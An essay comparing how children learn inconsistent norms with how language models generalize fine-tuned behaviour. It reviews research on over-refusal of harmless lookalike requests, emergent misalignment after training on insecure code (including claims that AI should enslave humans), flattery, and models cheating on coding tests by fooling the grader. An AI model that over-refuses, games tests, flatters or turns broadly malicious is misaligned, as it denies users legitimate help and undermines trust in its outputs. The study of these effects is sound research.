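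Dahl's observers recorded only the acts that mothers reacted to. The dissertation describes an earlier study in which mothers responded to 85% of transgressions that harmed others, 62% of those that endangered the child and 46% of those that caused inconvenience. If the same is true at home, a child who makes a mess gets a reaction about half the time, and the mother gives in or compromises in a tenth of those cases. Mothers seem to be least consistent about the norms they also rate as least important.

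### When forbidden behaviour sometimes pays

In *Effects of Inconsistent Punishment on Aggression in Children*, Deur and Parke (1970) tested a much harsher kind of inconsistency. They had boys punch a large doll. Some boys earned a marble for every punch. Others earned a marble for half of their punches and nothing for the rest. A mixed group earned marbles for half and heard an unpleasant buzzer after the other half.

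The researchers then stopped giving out marbles. Half of the boys in each group now got no response, while the other half heard the buzzer after every punch. The researchers counted how often each boy punched the doll before he chose to quit. The constant buzzer made boys quit sooner than no response did. Boys from the mixed group kept punching longest when they got no response, and they also tended to keep punching longest when they heard the constant buzzer.

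Psychologists have long known that behaviour fades slowly once intermittent rewards stop. One explanation is that the learner can't easily tell that they have stopped. Suppose a child whines for sweets and the parents decide never to give in again. If they used to give in 95% of the time, two refusals in a row are 400 times as likely under the new policy as under the old one. If they used to give in half of the time, it takes seven refusals for that ratio to pass 100. If they used to give in 10% of the time, it takes 44.

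This explanation does not fit all of Deur and Parke's results. The boys in the mixed group had always got either a marble or a buzzer, so they should have noticed that the game had changed the first time a punch produced neither. They still persisted longest. They had often heard the buzzer and then won a marble a punch or two later, so they may have learned that a bad result is no reason to stop. This would also explain why they kept punching when the buzzer was constant. Those who got no response may also have been relieved that the buzzer had stopped.

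The trouble seems to come from the occasional reward and not from irregular punishment as such. In an experiment by Acker and O'Leary (1996), in *Inconsistency of mothers' feedback and toddlers' misbehavior and negative affect*, mothers talked on the telephone while their toddlers demanded attention. The researchers told each mother how to respond:

- reprimand the demands consistently;
- reprimand half of the demands and respond warmly to the rest;
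- reprimand half and ignore the rest;
- reprimand and give attention to the same half, and ignore the rest.

Only the mixture of reprimands and warm responses led to high rates of demands and negative emotion. Toddlers whose mothers ignored half of their demands did not behave worse, although they too were reprimanded only half of the time. Other toddlers got attention as often as those in the harmful condition, but always together with a reprimand. The reprimand may have spoiled the pleasure of the attention, or it may have made clear that the demand was unacceptable. The experiment measured what toddlers did during the mixed feedback, not how long the habit lasted afterwards.

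Outside the laboratory, the link between inconsistency and misbehaviour is harder to interpret. *Inconsistent parenting* (1989) found that mothers of preschoolers with conduct problems failed to follow through on their demands in a larger share of conflicts at home than other mothers did. In New Zealand, *Strict and inconsistent discipline in childhood* (1991) found that inconsistent discipline was associated with early behaviour problems, while strict discipline was not. But a child who argues about every demand will wear down parents who would have been consistent with an easier child. The laboratory experiments are better evidence that inconsistency itself does harm, though they cover minutes rather than years.

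### Making inconsistent input regular

Children sometimes replace inconsistency with a rule of their own. The clearest evidence comes from grammar. In *Regularizing Unpredictable Variation*, Hudson Kam and Newport (2005) taught adults and young children a small invented language with a word similar to "the". In one version, the word appeared with only 60% of the nouns, and nothing in the sentence determined when. Adults used it about as often as they had heard it. Children tended to be more systematic, and some used it with almost every noun while others left it out.

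In *Getting It Right by Getting It Wrong* (2009), the same researchers kept the main word at 60% but split the remaining 40% among several other words. Adults roughly reproduced the mixture when there were two other words, but used the main word almost all the time when there were 16. Children made the language regular in nearly all cases. The difference between adults and children is therefore partly one of degree, since adults also simplify when there is too much variation to keep track of.

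A regular rule can be a reasonable guess. If one form appears at random 60% of the time, a learner who always predicts it will be right 60% of the time, while a learner who predicts it at random in 60% of cases will be right only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). The rule becomes a problem later if the variation turns out to have a pattern and the learner has stopped looking for one.

Something similar may happen with norms. Killen and Smetana (2015) describe Ross's research on disputes over toys that one child owns and another is playing with. When mothers stepped in, they were inconsistent about which child should have the toy, because they mainly wanted peace. Ross concluded that children work out ideas about property rights from their disputes with siblings and other children, and adopt only the parental messages that seem fair.

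Children can also apply a rule too widely. English-speaking children who have learned to add "-ed" say "goed" and "comed", often after months of saying "went" and "came" correctly. Marcus and colleagues (1992), in *Overregularization in Language Acquisition*, measured these errors in 11,521 irregular past tenses from the everyday speech of 83 children. The median error rate was 2.5%, and errors continued at a low rate from the age of two into the school years.

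Parents seldom correct such errors, so correction can't be the main reason they disappear. Marcus and colleagues argue that children store irregular forms in memory, and that a stored form blocks the rule. When a child fails to retrieve "went" quickly enough, the child applies the rule and says "goed". Children made fewer errors with the irregular forms that their parents used most often, as this account predicts. Children recover by learning the exceptions better, one verb at a time, without having to give up the rule.

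If norms work in the same way, a child who has learned not to interrupt adults will remember the common exceptions, such as needing the toilet, and get the rare ones wrong for longest. But the analogy has several weaknesses:

- Whenever parents say "went", they show the child what to say instead of "goed". Somebody who wrongly believes that an act is forbidden may see others do it only rarely, and may not learn from this that the act is acceptable.
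- Nobody has a stake in whether the past tense of "go" is regular. A child who wants her brother's toy has a reason to prefer one version of a norm.
- The learners in the invented language heard variation, but nobody rewarded and punished them for the same sentence. Inconsistent grammar resembles a crowd in which some people return their trays and others don't, more than a father who forbids jumping one day and laughs about it the next.
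- The exceptions to a norm usually have a reason, whereas a child can't work out from the meaning of "go" that its past tense is "went".

The last difference should make norms easier to learn than irregular verbs, as long as someone tells the child the reason or the child can guess it.

### Correction with a reason

The psychologist Martin Hoffman argued that children internalize a norm more readily when parents explain how the child's act affects other people. To internalize a norm is to accept it as one's own and follow it even when nobody is watching. Hoffman called such explanations induction and contrasted them with threats, force and the withdrawal of affection. In his account, a parent has to apply some pressure to make the child listen, but too much makes the child think about the angry parent instead of the person who was hurt.

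In *Impact of Parental Discipline Methods on the Child's Internalization of Values*, Grusec and Goodnow (1994) argued that no method works equally well for every child and every misdeed. They divided internalization into two steps, in which the child first understands the parent's message correctly and then accepts it. A reason can succeed at one step and fail at the other. For example, "Don't jump, the baby is asleep" is clear, but a child who can hear the baby babbling next door will probably reject it. Inconsistent correction interferes with the first step, because the child can't tell what the message is.

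Many studies have found that children whose parents explain more are better behaved or show a stronger conscience. But most of these studies only measured explanations and children's behaviour or conscience, then compared families. A calm child is easier to reason with, so good behaviour may lead to explanations as well as the other way round. Parents who explain a lot may also be warmer, and they pass on genes that may affect how their children behave.

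The associations also vary a good deal between groups. According to Killen and Smetana, Kochanska and colleagues found that mothers' gentle discipline with explanations helped conscience develop only in relatively fearful children, but this result did not replicate in two samples of fathers. In another study that Killen and Smetana review, explanations were associated with a stronger moral identity in middle adolescence but not in younger children.

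In *Caregivers' Everyday Moral Reasoning Predicts Young Children's Aggressive, Prosocial, and Moral Development*, Essler and Paulus followed families over time instead of measuring them once. On nine consecutive evenings, 220 mothers in Germany reported the most serious thing their child had done to somebody that day and how they had reacted. Five months later, the children of mothers who had responded with more reasoning were less aggressive and did more sharing and comforting.

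The order of events makes it more plausible that reasoning had an effect, but the evidence is still weak. Only 72 mothers took part in the second round, and the researchers had calculated that they needed 103. The mothers reported both their own reactions and their children's behaviour. They filled in the questionnaires on aggression only in the second round, so the children whose mothers reasoned more may have been less aggressive from the start.

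The study's measure of reasoning also differs from Hoffman's idea of it. Essler and Paulus grouped mothers' remarks by which ones tended to occur together. The reasoning group included "You are not allowed to do that!" along with questions about the child's motives and the victim's feelings. "That hurts!" was grouped with "No!" and "Give that back!", although it names the kind of consequence that Hoffman wanted parents to point out. The result may therefore have more to do with talking at length than with giving reasons.

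*Disciplining young children* (1995) reviewed studies that directly tested whether adults' explanations and instructions change young children's behaviour. Under most circumstances, the explanations and instructions did not change problem behaviour. This is strong evidence against expecting an explanation to stop a three-year-old from biting, but weaker evidence against the idea that reasons clarify what a rule covers, since a child can understand a rule and still want to bite.

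None of these studies measured whether giving a reason helps a child infer the scope of a rule, but there is a good argument that it should. One mother in Dahl's research said, "Don't get your toys out now because we're going to Grandpa's house." From the reason, the child can tell that the ban applies only when the family is about to leave, which explains why toys were fine yesterday and forbidden today. More than half of the corrections Dahl recorded included no reason.

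### Predictions for contradictory feedback

These studies suggest that a learner may respond to contradictory feedback in two ways. If the old behaviour is still occasionally rewarded, the learner keeps doing it. If the feedback varies without any pattern the learner can detect, the learner settles on a rule that is simpler than the feedback. Giving the learner a reason should help to avoid both, because the learner then knows which reaction applies when.

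The formulas for preference training also lead to both outcomes, but through a different mechanism. Suppose a model starts out adding a warning to half of its answers, and raters are evenly split on whether they want one. Their preferences cancel out, so answers with and without a warning get the same score, and the optimal solution is for the model to keep adding a warning to half of its answers.

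If 60% of the raters prefer the answer with a warning, that answer scores 0.41 points higher. With β at 1, the optimal model adds a warning 60% of the time, matching the raters' disagreement much as adults reproduced the inconsistent grammar. With β at 0.1, it adds one 98% of the time, which is closer to what the children did. Fine-tuning on example answers, 60% of which contain a warning, would train the model to add one 60% of the time. The same disagreement should therefore produce a simple rule after preference training at a low β, but a mixture after fine-tuning on examples.

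Slow fading, however, should not carry over to models. A reward model fit to all the comparisons at once can only reflect the totals. If the first 100 comparisons all favour the warning, it takes more than 100 contrary ones to outweigh them, but if the first 100 are evenly split, one contrary comparison is enough to tip the balance. Mixed feedback should therefore make a model's behaviour easier to reverse, whereas it made the boys' punching harder to stop. If a language model did keep a habit longer after mixed feedback, it would have learned something from the inconsistency that the formula doesn't capture.

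The children's "goed" errors suggest that a model's recovery will also be uneven. After training on counterexamples, a model will probably get common exceptions right first and still make occasional mistakes on rare ones. A low overall error rate could hide these mistakes, just as a rate of one in 40 hides which verbs a child gets wrong.

Standard preference comparisons don't include reasons. Suppose journalists want a warning and quizmasters don't. If the prompt doesn't show who is asking, a model can't satisfy both, however many comparisons it gets. If the prompt does show this, their choices no longer conflict, and the model can learn when to warn. A stated reason should help to the extent that it also distinguishes the two groups. "The reader will publish this" would do so, but "it is more helpful" would not, because both groups could say that about the answer they prefer.

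## Training experiments: how far a trained behaviour spreads

The training formulas show how a model could come to refuse a question about killing a frozen computer program. To find out whether this happens, researchers fine-tune a model on one narrow kind of example, then test it with requests or system prompts that were not in the training.

Most of these experiments use supervised examples, with one answer per prompt, rather than preference comparisons. The argument about one-sided data applies to both methods, so supervised experiments are a fair test of it, but they are weaker evidence about anything that depends on raters or reward models.

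### What remains of a harmful request

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, took requests that they had trained models to refuse, removed the harmful part, and tested whether the models refused the harmless remainder. For example, they trained models to refuse a request for ways to break into a locked office filing cabinet and steal sensitive documents, then tested them with a request for legal and secure ways to get documents out of an office filing cabinet.

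The procedure had four steps:

1. GPT-4o listed everything harmless in a training request.
2. GPT-4o rewrote the request, keeping the harmless parts and changing only what made it harmful.
3. The researchers gave the rewritten request to GPT-4o as an ordinary question. If GPT-4o did not agree to help, they repeated the extraction.
4. They fine-tuned a model on the original harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, and counted how many of the remnants it refused.

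GPT-4o also produced three looser versions of each remnant. The first reworded it without changing the content, the second could omit a detail, and the third could omit anything. The loosest version of the filing-cabinet request was only a question about how to obtain documents safely from an office.

The table shows how often an "uncensored" version of Meta's Llama 3, which rarely refuses anything, refused these harmless requests. For the last column, the researchers also trained the model on general harmless instructions paired with helpful answers.

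| Harmless request | Before training | Trained on harmful requests alone | Trained with general harmless data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remnant | 3.63% | 100% | 71.37% |
| Same content, new wording | 3.23% | 100% | 70.56% |
| One detail dropped | 3.21% | 99.60% | 64.26% |
| Freely shortened | 2.01% | 96.39% | 45.38% |

The 100% is weaker support than it appears for the prediction that a model trained on one-sided data will apply a norm too widely, because a model trained only on refusals can fit every example by refusing everything, which is also the shortest rule available. The last column is more informative because the training data there included ordinary instructions with helpful answers, which don't fit "always refuse", and the model still refused 71% of the remnants.

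The refusals also became rarer as the requests moved further from the training examples. A model that had inferred a rule such as "refuse anything about other people's offices" should refuse the looser versions just as often, as long as they were still about offices. The gradual decline fits a model that responds to how closely a request resembles the training examples. Llama 2, trained with a slightly different method, followed the same pattern. After training with general harmless data, it refused 67% of the remnants and 32% of the freely shortened requests.

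### Counterexamples near the boundary

A counterexample helps only if the competing rules classify it differently. A request for a pancake recipe is acceptable under both a rule against burglary and a rule against any mention of filing cabinets, so a helpful answer to it doesn't show which rule is right. The remnants are exactly the requests that such rules classify differently.

Xue and colleagues therefore paired 248 remnants with helpful answers and used them instead of the general harmless data, a set of about 22,000 instructions called Alpaca. The table gives the results for the Llama 3 model. In the first five rows, a low number is better because the requests are harmless. In the last two, a low number means the model answers few harmful requests.

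| Test | Before training | With 22,000 general examples | With 248 matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses general user questions | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| Refuses school maths problems | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Refuses database tasks | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| Refuses harmless requests from JailbreakBench | 10.0% | 96.0% | 56.0% |
| Refuses harmless lookalikes from OR-Bench | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
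| Answers harmful requests from SorryBench | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |
| Answers harmful requests from HEx-PHI | 84.6% | 0% | 2.1% |

A set of examples about one-ninetieth the size limited the refusals far more, but lowered safety by two to seven percentage points. On all five tests, this model still refused more often than before training, although the paper describes refusals as falling below their original level.

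The results depended on how closely the harmless examples resembled the harmful requests. When the researchers built the harmless data from looser versions of the remnants, the model refused 55% to 60% of general user questions, about as many as with Alpaca. But it also answered fewer harmful requests, about 4% on SorryBench. Training a model to help with requests that closely resemble harmful ones apparently makes it slightly more willing to help with the harmful ones too.

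Resemblance explains much of the spread in this experiment, but evidently not the maths refusals. The model trained with general data refused nearly all the school maths problems, although they bear no resemblance to requests about crimes such as burglary. Xue and colleagues point out that words like "inject" and "drop" are harmless in database work but suspicious elsewhere, which could explain the refused database tasks but not the maths. Another model, Qwen2.5, refused 30% of the maths problems after the same kind of training. The rates are approximate because the researchers detected refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", but this is unlikely to account for a rise from 0% to 96%.

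A Bayesian learner can work out how far a rule applies from one decisive example. The 248 counterexamples moved the model in the predicted direction, but it still refused a fifth of general questions.

### Why correct examples are not enough

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, tracked refusals during training. They fine-tuned three models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. As the models refused more harmful requests, they also refused more harmless requests that resembled them. In one such pair, the harmful request was about how to terminate people the user dislikes, and the harmless one was about how to eliminate jobs at a company. In the smallest model, the probability of refusing even a question about how hurricanes form reached about 10% partway through training.

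The researchers explain this by how a training step on one prompt affects another. Training on a harmful prompt x adjusts the weights so that a refusal becomes more likely. The same adjustment changes the answer to a different prompt x′, roughly in proportion to a similarity K:

change in P(refusal | x′) ∝ K(x′, x)

K is high if the model's outputs on the two prompts depend on the weights in similar ways. Lu and colleagues estimated it from the model's gradients, which describe how the outputs change when the weights change slightly. K was high for harmful requests and their lookalikes throughout training, so training the model to refuse one also taught it to refuse the other.

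In this account, how far refusals spread depends on similarities the model learned in pretraining, not on any inference about the norm's scope. The account is closer to the theory that people compare new cases with remembered examples than to the Bayesian theory that they weigh rules.

Lu and colleagues tried to remove the similarity before applying the usual safety training. They trained each model on 250 lookalikes and 500 harmful requests using contrastive learning, which teaches a model to make its internal states more similar for examples from the same group and less similar for examples from different groups.

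On OR-Bench, Qwen2.5-7B went from answering 34% of the harmless prompts that look harmful to answering 71%, and Llama 3 went from 59% to 85%. Their safety scores fell by only one or two points. Llama 3 also lost some general ability. Its accuracy on a set of science questions, for example, fell from 45% to 39%.

The researchers also added lookalikes from the same collection, paired with helpful answers, directly to the safety training. That raised Qwen2.5-7B to 53% and did not help Llama 3 on this test. Xue and colleagues got a much larger improvement from a similar number of counterexamples. This may have been because they made theirs from the same requests the model was learning to refuse, but the two experiments also used different models and data.

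*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026), by Chen, Hao and colleagues, examines why models keep refusing harmless lookalikes of harmful requests even when the training data include correct answers to them. The researchers compared the direction in which each training example changes the model's weights. Harmful examples all changed the weights in much the same direction, partly because refusals are so repetitive, so their effects added up, while helpful answers to lookalikes changed them in many different directions. The combined change from the harmful examples was also closer in direction to the change produced by training the model to refuse a lookalike than to the change produced by training it to answer.

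This exposes a gap in the theoretical argument about counterexamples. Fine-tuning makes many small adjustments to the weights, and the adjustments from a few counterexamples can be too weak to offset those from the refusals. The argument fits a learner that chooses between finished rules, which would reject a rule that refuses too much because it has a high loss on a counterexample.

In practice, counterexamples still helped a lot. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat, which already refused too much, on 200 harmful requests, 200 ordinary ones and 100 harmless ones that resembled harmful requests. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of difficult OR-Bench requests that the model answered from 26% to 66%. Adding only contrastive learning brought the share to 69%. The researchers' full method, which also removes the part of each lookalike's adjustment that lies along the main refusal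 directions, reached 77%.

They also retrained Lu and colleagues' method on their own data. The method reached 73% on this test, but across three models and five tests, ordinary fine-tuning did better in eight of the 15 comparisons. Separating the internal states of the two groups therefore does not reliably improve on showing the model enough correct answers.

### From insecure code to general misconduct

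Similarity between requests can explain why a model refuses to discuss filing cabinets, but it is less obvious why training a model to write bad code would change what it says about the future of humanity.

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which each answer was only code, with a security flaw that it didn't mention. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new coding tasks. On selected questions unrelated to code, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The misaligned answers included harmful or illegal advice and claims that AI should enslave humans. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

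Several control experiments narrowed down the cause:

- Models trained on secure code did not show similar misconduct.
- Models trained on the same insecure code did not show it either if the user had asked for flawed code, for example for teaching.
- Models trained to comply with harmful requests did comply with them, but did not become broadly misaligned. The insecure-code models mostly still refused such requests.

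Since the same code had different effects, Betley and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the intention the answers seem to reveal. Someone who gives flawed code to an unsuspecting user, rather than for a lesson, is probably malicious. Children and adults made similar inferences about accidental actions and untrustworthy punishers.

So what a model learns from its training examples depends partly on what it learned in pretraining about who would give such answers and why. But it cannot check with its trainers whether they meant to teach it malice. By the size principle, a person who saw 6,000 examples, all of insecure code, should become very confident that the lesson was only about code. None of these studies gave the same examples to people, so the comparison with people rests on theory.

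Models may find a broad behaviour easier to learn than a narrow one. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarizes research that found that a general tendency towards misconduct is a more stable solution than one confined to the training task, and fits the data with a lower loss. This is consistent with the suspicion that fine-tuning favours rules with short descriptions, because "be malicious" is shorter than "be malicious when writing code, and otherwise be helpful".

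Emergent misalignment was nearly absent in weaker models but appeared in about 50% of GPT-4.1's answers. The more capable learners in the dog-training experiments also ended up further from what their teachers wanted, but they had found a loophole in the rewards, whereas GPT-4.1 had no reward to exploit. A more capable model may instead draw more conclusions from the same examples.

The effect doesn't depend on earlier training on human preferences. Betley and colleagues also found it in a version of Qwen2.5-Coder that had only been pretrained. That model answered every question with code, so they had to embed their questions in a programming task, which made it harder to separate general misconduct from insecure code.

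The misconduct spread across topics but remained partly tied to the form of the training data. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o to continue lists of numbers, using continuations written by a model that had been instructed to be evil. These often included numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The trained model gave the most misaligned answers when questions had the same format as the training data. The insecure-code models also misbehaved more when asked to answer in the form of Python code, including some models that had seemed unaffected. A test that uses only ordinary questions can therefore miss what a model has learned.

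### Giving the behaviour another explanation

If the apparent intention determines what a model learns, developers should be able to change what it learns by supplying a different explanation. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) did this in *Inoculation Prompting*. They added a system prompt requesting the unwanted trait to the training examples, then tested the model without that prompt.

In the simplest demonstration, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to maths problems that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training examples had no special prompt, the model learned both habits. When they began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, but still often in capitals. When the prompt was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish with normal capitalisation.

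Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt makes the trait less surprising, which leaves less for training to change. In a simplified calculation, training that raises the probability p of an answer increases that answer's score in proportion to 1 − p. If a model would answer in Spanish 1% of the time without the prompt and 95% of the time with it, the prompt lowers 1 − p from 0.99 to 0.05, so the increase would be about a twentieth as large.

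The method also worked against emergent misalignment. Adding the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every training example substantially reduced misconduct in models trained on insecure code, on examples of cheating on tasks, or on eccentric opinions about art and music. The opinions, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, were harmless, but training on them without the prompt had also caused misconduct. Models trained with the prompt still learned the narrow behaviour and showed it when tested without the prompt.

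The prompt's meaning mattered. A prompt that described the hidden flaws in the code worked, but a similarly worded prompt that didn't mention flaws did not. The researchers also taught a model that someone named Bob speaks Spanish. The prompt "You are Bob" then reduced the spread of Spanish about as well as a direct instruction. The same method worked less well with Alice, who wrote in capitals.

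These results support the prediction that a stated reason can help a learner limit where it applies a rule. The system prompt supplies an explanation that no longer holds once the prompt is removed, much like the trip to Grandpa's house that explained one mother's ban on toys. But the prompt doesn't have to give a good reason, or even a true one, as long as it makes the answers less surprising.

Inoculation prompting also doesn't erase what the model has learned. Tan and colleagues found that even the prompt "You write secure code" could bring the misconduct back. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, measured this in two Qwen2.5 models, using five sets of bad advice on topics such as medicine and finance and including the malicious-assistant prompt in training. The smaller model later gave misaligned answers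 1.2% of the time without a system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the training prompt.

They then tried many other prompts to see which brought the behaviour back. Similarity in wording to the training prompt predicted this only moderately, with rank correlations of 0.67 and 0.51 in the two models. Similarity between the internal states that the prompts produced predicted it better (0.89 and 0.77). For writing in capitals, similarity in wording did not help predict the behaviour (−0.24 and −0.19), while similarity in internal states predicted it very well (0.90 and 0.92).

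A developer who reads two prompts therefore cannot reliably tell whether a model will treat them as the same context.

### How close a context is to the default

Developers often train a model under one fixed system prompt and use it under others. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied when a trained behaviour stays confined to the prompt it was trained under. They trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on four behaviours, each under 15 system prompts, which made 120 fine-tuned models. The behaviours were mentioning goblins (inspired by an episode with a released OpenAI model), reasoning briefly, flattering the user, and cheating on coding tests.

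They measured how closely each behaviour stayed with its context as

narrowness = rate under the training prompt − average rate under other prompts

leaving out prompts that asked for the behaviour. If a model mentions goblins in 90% of its answers under the training prompt and in 30% under the others, its narrowness is 60 points. If it mentions them equally often everywhere, its narrowness is zero.

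The researchers propose that a model has a default persona, the character it shows without a system prompt, and that this persona also influences its behaviour under other prompts. Training under a prompt that evokes a persona close to the default changes the shared persona, so the trained behaviour spreads to other prompts. Training under a prompt that evokes a very different persona mostly changes the model's behaviour under that prompt.

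To test this, they measured the distance between personas before training. They ran 10,000 web texts through the model under each prompt, averaged its internal states at the end of the input, and compared this average with the one under the default prompt. The greater the distance, the narrower the behaviour was after training. The average correlation over the four behaviours was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. (The paper's abstract mistakenly describes this as a correlation with similarity.) Squaring these figures suggests that distance accounts for roughly half the variation in Qwen and a third in Llama.

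A correlation could have other causes, such as the wording of distant prompts, so the researchers also changed the distance directly. They used ordinary web texts to train a model to give the same answers under a "playful mentor" prompt as under the default prompt. They then trained the target behaviours under the mentor prompt.

| Training before the target behaviour | Distance from default | Narrowness: goblins | Narrowness: flattery | Narrowness: cheating |
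|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0221 | 61.9 | 26.0 | 18.5 |
| Mentor answers like the default | 0.0014 | 51.3 | 5.6 | −0.1 |
| Two unrelated personas made alike | 0.0211 | 62.4 | 16.9 | 26.0 |

Bringing the mentor closer to the default made all three behaviours spread more widely, as the theory predicts, though the goblins still appeared mostly in the mentor's responses. The control in the last row barely changed the distance but still reduced the narrowness of flattery by nine points, so part of flattery's wider spread probably came from the additional training itself.

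Earlier lessons can have a similar effect. Zhao and colleagues first trained a model to mention goblins under the default prompt, then taught it flattery under other prompts. The flattery spread more widely than it did without the goblin training, with an average narrowness of 7.4 points instead of 20.7. This resembles the effect of earlier rules in Ayars and Nichols's experiments, but their participants had formed an expectation about rules, whereas the goblin training had moved the model's other personas closer to the default.

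Children can limit a game's rule to the place where they learned it. A system prompt that accompanies every training example marks a context just as clearly, but it was not enough to confine the trained behaviour to that context. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen cheated in 69% of coding tests under that prompt and in 69.5% under the other prompts.

The researchers did limit the spread when they showed the model what should stay the same, by penalising it for changing its answers under the default prompt. Cheating under prompts other than the training prompt dropped to 10.7%, while cheating under the training prompt rose slightly to 74.2%. For goblins, the rate under other prompts fell from 39.4% to 4.5%. The penalty applied only to the default prompt, but it also worked for many prompts the model had not seen in training. This supports the prediction that counterexamples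 narrow a rule most easily when something in the prompt distinguishes them from the original cases.

Another experiment tested a trained tendency against an explicit instruction. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to accept harmful requests without a system prompt, which raised its acceptance rate from 0% to 100%. A system prompt telling it to refuse such requests reduced the rate to 26.2%. The original model accepted none when given the same instruction. In the opposite test, instructing the original model to accept harmful requests raised its acceptance rate from 0% to 76.1%.

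In both tests, the instruction prevailed in about three-quarters of cases, although Leibo and colleagues expect implicit norms, stored in the weights, to override explicit ones when the two conflict. Still, the instruction could not fully suppress the tendency left by training, which is a serious problem for safety.

### Where predictions of spread fail

*Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) notes that researchers have repeatedly been surprised by how models generalize. A forecast is more useful to a developer than a later explanation. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (November 2026), Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues tested how well such generalization can be forecast.

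They trained five models to give unsafe or flattering answers on one topic and measured how often the same behaviour appeared on others. Across models and training settings, the two rates were related by

Φ⁻¹(rate on the new topic) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate on the training topic)

Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28. The slope β measures how strongly the behaviour spreads as the model learns it. For each of the 14 main pairs of topics, a single line fitted the results for all the models well, with an R² of at least 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit.

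A good fit to known results does not guarantee a good forecast. When the researchers predicted each model's results from those of the other four, the median R² was still 0.94 for flattery but only 0.67 for unsafe answers. OLMo-3-7B differed clearly from the rest. When it learned to give dangerous advice about extreme sports, its slope for medical questions was 0.16, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other models.

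Suppose the line passes through 50% on both topics. If unsafe answers about sports rise from 50% to 90%, a slope of 0.5 implies that unsafe answers to medical questions rise to 74%, but OLMo's slope of 0.16 implies a rise to only 58%. A developer who had fitted the line to other models would have badly overestimated the spread in OLMo.

The forecast also requires test results from the new topic for at least some models, so it can't predict spread to an untested topic. It also depends on the training method. Updating only the last few layers of a model generally reduced the slope for unsafe answers, but not for flattery, which spread almost completely to every topic tested. Common ways of restraining training, such as penalizing large weights, hardly changed the slope and reduced the spread mostly by making the model learn less.

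*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026) found that rates of emergent misalignment depend on the dataset, the model and the training setup. It compared eight models and 13 datasets under one procedure, and separated real misconduct from answers that were bad only because the model had become less capable. A figure such as the 20% for GPT-4o therefore applies to one experiment and is not a general estimate of how far the effects of narrow training spread.

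The theories of human learning predict the direction of a rule's errors, but none provides a number like β. They also don't explain why flattery spreads more evenly than dangerous advice. Perhaps this is because flattery fits any conversation, while what counts as dangerous depends on the topic.

### Rewards in place of examples

None of the experiments above trained a model on people's choices between two answers. Two of the studies included reinforcement learning, which is closer to the final step of preference training, but both used scores from an automatic check instead of a reward model.

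Xue and colleagues repeated their refusal experiment using a rule that scored whether an answer was harmful and a penalty for drifting from the starting model. With general harmless data, the Llama 3 model refused only 6.7% of general user questions and no maths problems, compared with 57.2% and 95.8% after supervised training. But it still refused 98.5% of the OR-Bench lookalikes. Matched examples reduced this to 57.1%, but they also weakened the model's refusal of harmful requests more than before, and it answered 25.3% of those in SorryBench instead of 8.2%.

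Reinforcement learning thus stopped refusals from spreading to distant requests but did little to stop them from spreading to close ones. This is roughly what we would expect if the penalty for drifting protects behaviour on ordinary prompts but has little effect on prompts near the boundary.

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a grader that a program could fool by supplying its own test that always passed. The model learned to do this, and then cheated in 42% to 55% of cases under all four prompts, including one that explicitly prohibited it. A learner that takes rewards at face value should exploit such a flaw, as Fido would walk in circles for biscuits.

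The penalty for changing the model's default behaviour reduced cheating to 0.2% or less under every prompt and preserved the gains in accuracy. In the supervised experiments, the same kind of penalty had confined cheating to its training prompt. When the model was trained with rewards, the penalty prevented cheating under that prompt too, perhaps because the model rarely tried to cheat and so was seldom rewarded for it. An ordinary penalty for drifting also stopped the cheating, but the model learned little about programming.

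Inoculation prompting worked much less well in reinforcement learning. When the training prompt encouraged cheating, the model still cheated in 23% to 45% of cases under other prompts, and the results varied widely between runs. The explanation for the method's success in supervised training is that the prompt raises the probability the model assigns to answers someone else wrote. That may not apply to reinforcement learning, where the model writes the answers itself.

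Preference training adds two things that none of these experiments contained. The first is a worse answer to the same prompt, which could make the reason for a refusal clearer or add another accidental difference. The second is a reward model, which can learn too broad a norm before the language model learns anything from it. To test this directly, researchers could train a reward model on comparisons in which raters preferred refusals of harmful requests, then have it score helpful answers and refusals for the harmless remnants.

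## Training experiments: contradictory preferences and recovery

The narrow training sets in these experiments contained mostly consistent examples, but human raters often disagree. When two of the contractors who helped train InstructGPT compared the same pair of answers, they disagreed more than a quarter of the time. Preference training still has to turn such conflicting choices into one score per answer.

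### Why raters contradict each other

Suppose raters choose answer X over answer Y 69% of the time. This could happen for very different reasons:

- Everyone would prefer X after reading both answers properly, but raters make 62% of their choices at random.
- 69% of the raters always prefer X, and the rest always prefer Y.
- Raters mostly agree within any one setting, but they want X in some settings and Y in others, and nobody recorded the setting.

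Suppose raters prefer answer X to answer Y in 69% of comparisons. If the split comes from careless rating, the model should give X. If it comes from disagreement among raters, no single answer suits everyone, and somebody has to decide whose preference counts. If it arises because the better answer depends on the setting, the model should give X in some settings and Y in others. A reward model can't distinguish these cases, because the Bradley–Terry formula converts a 69% preference for X into a score 0.80 points higher than Y's, whatever the cause.

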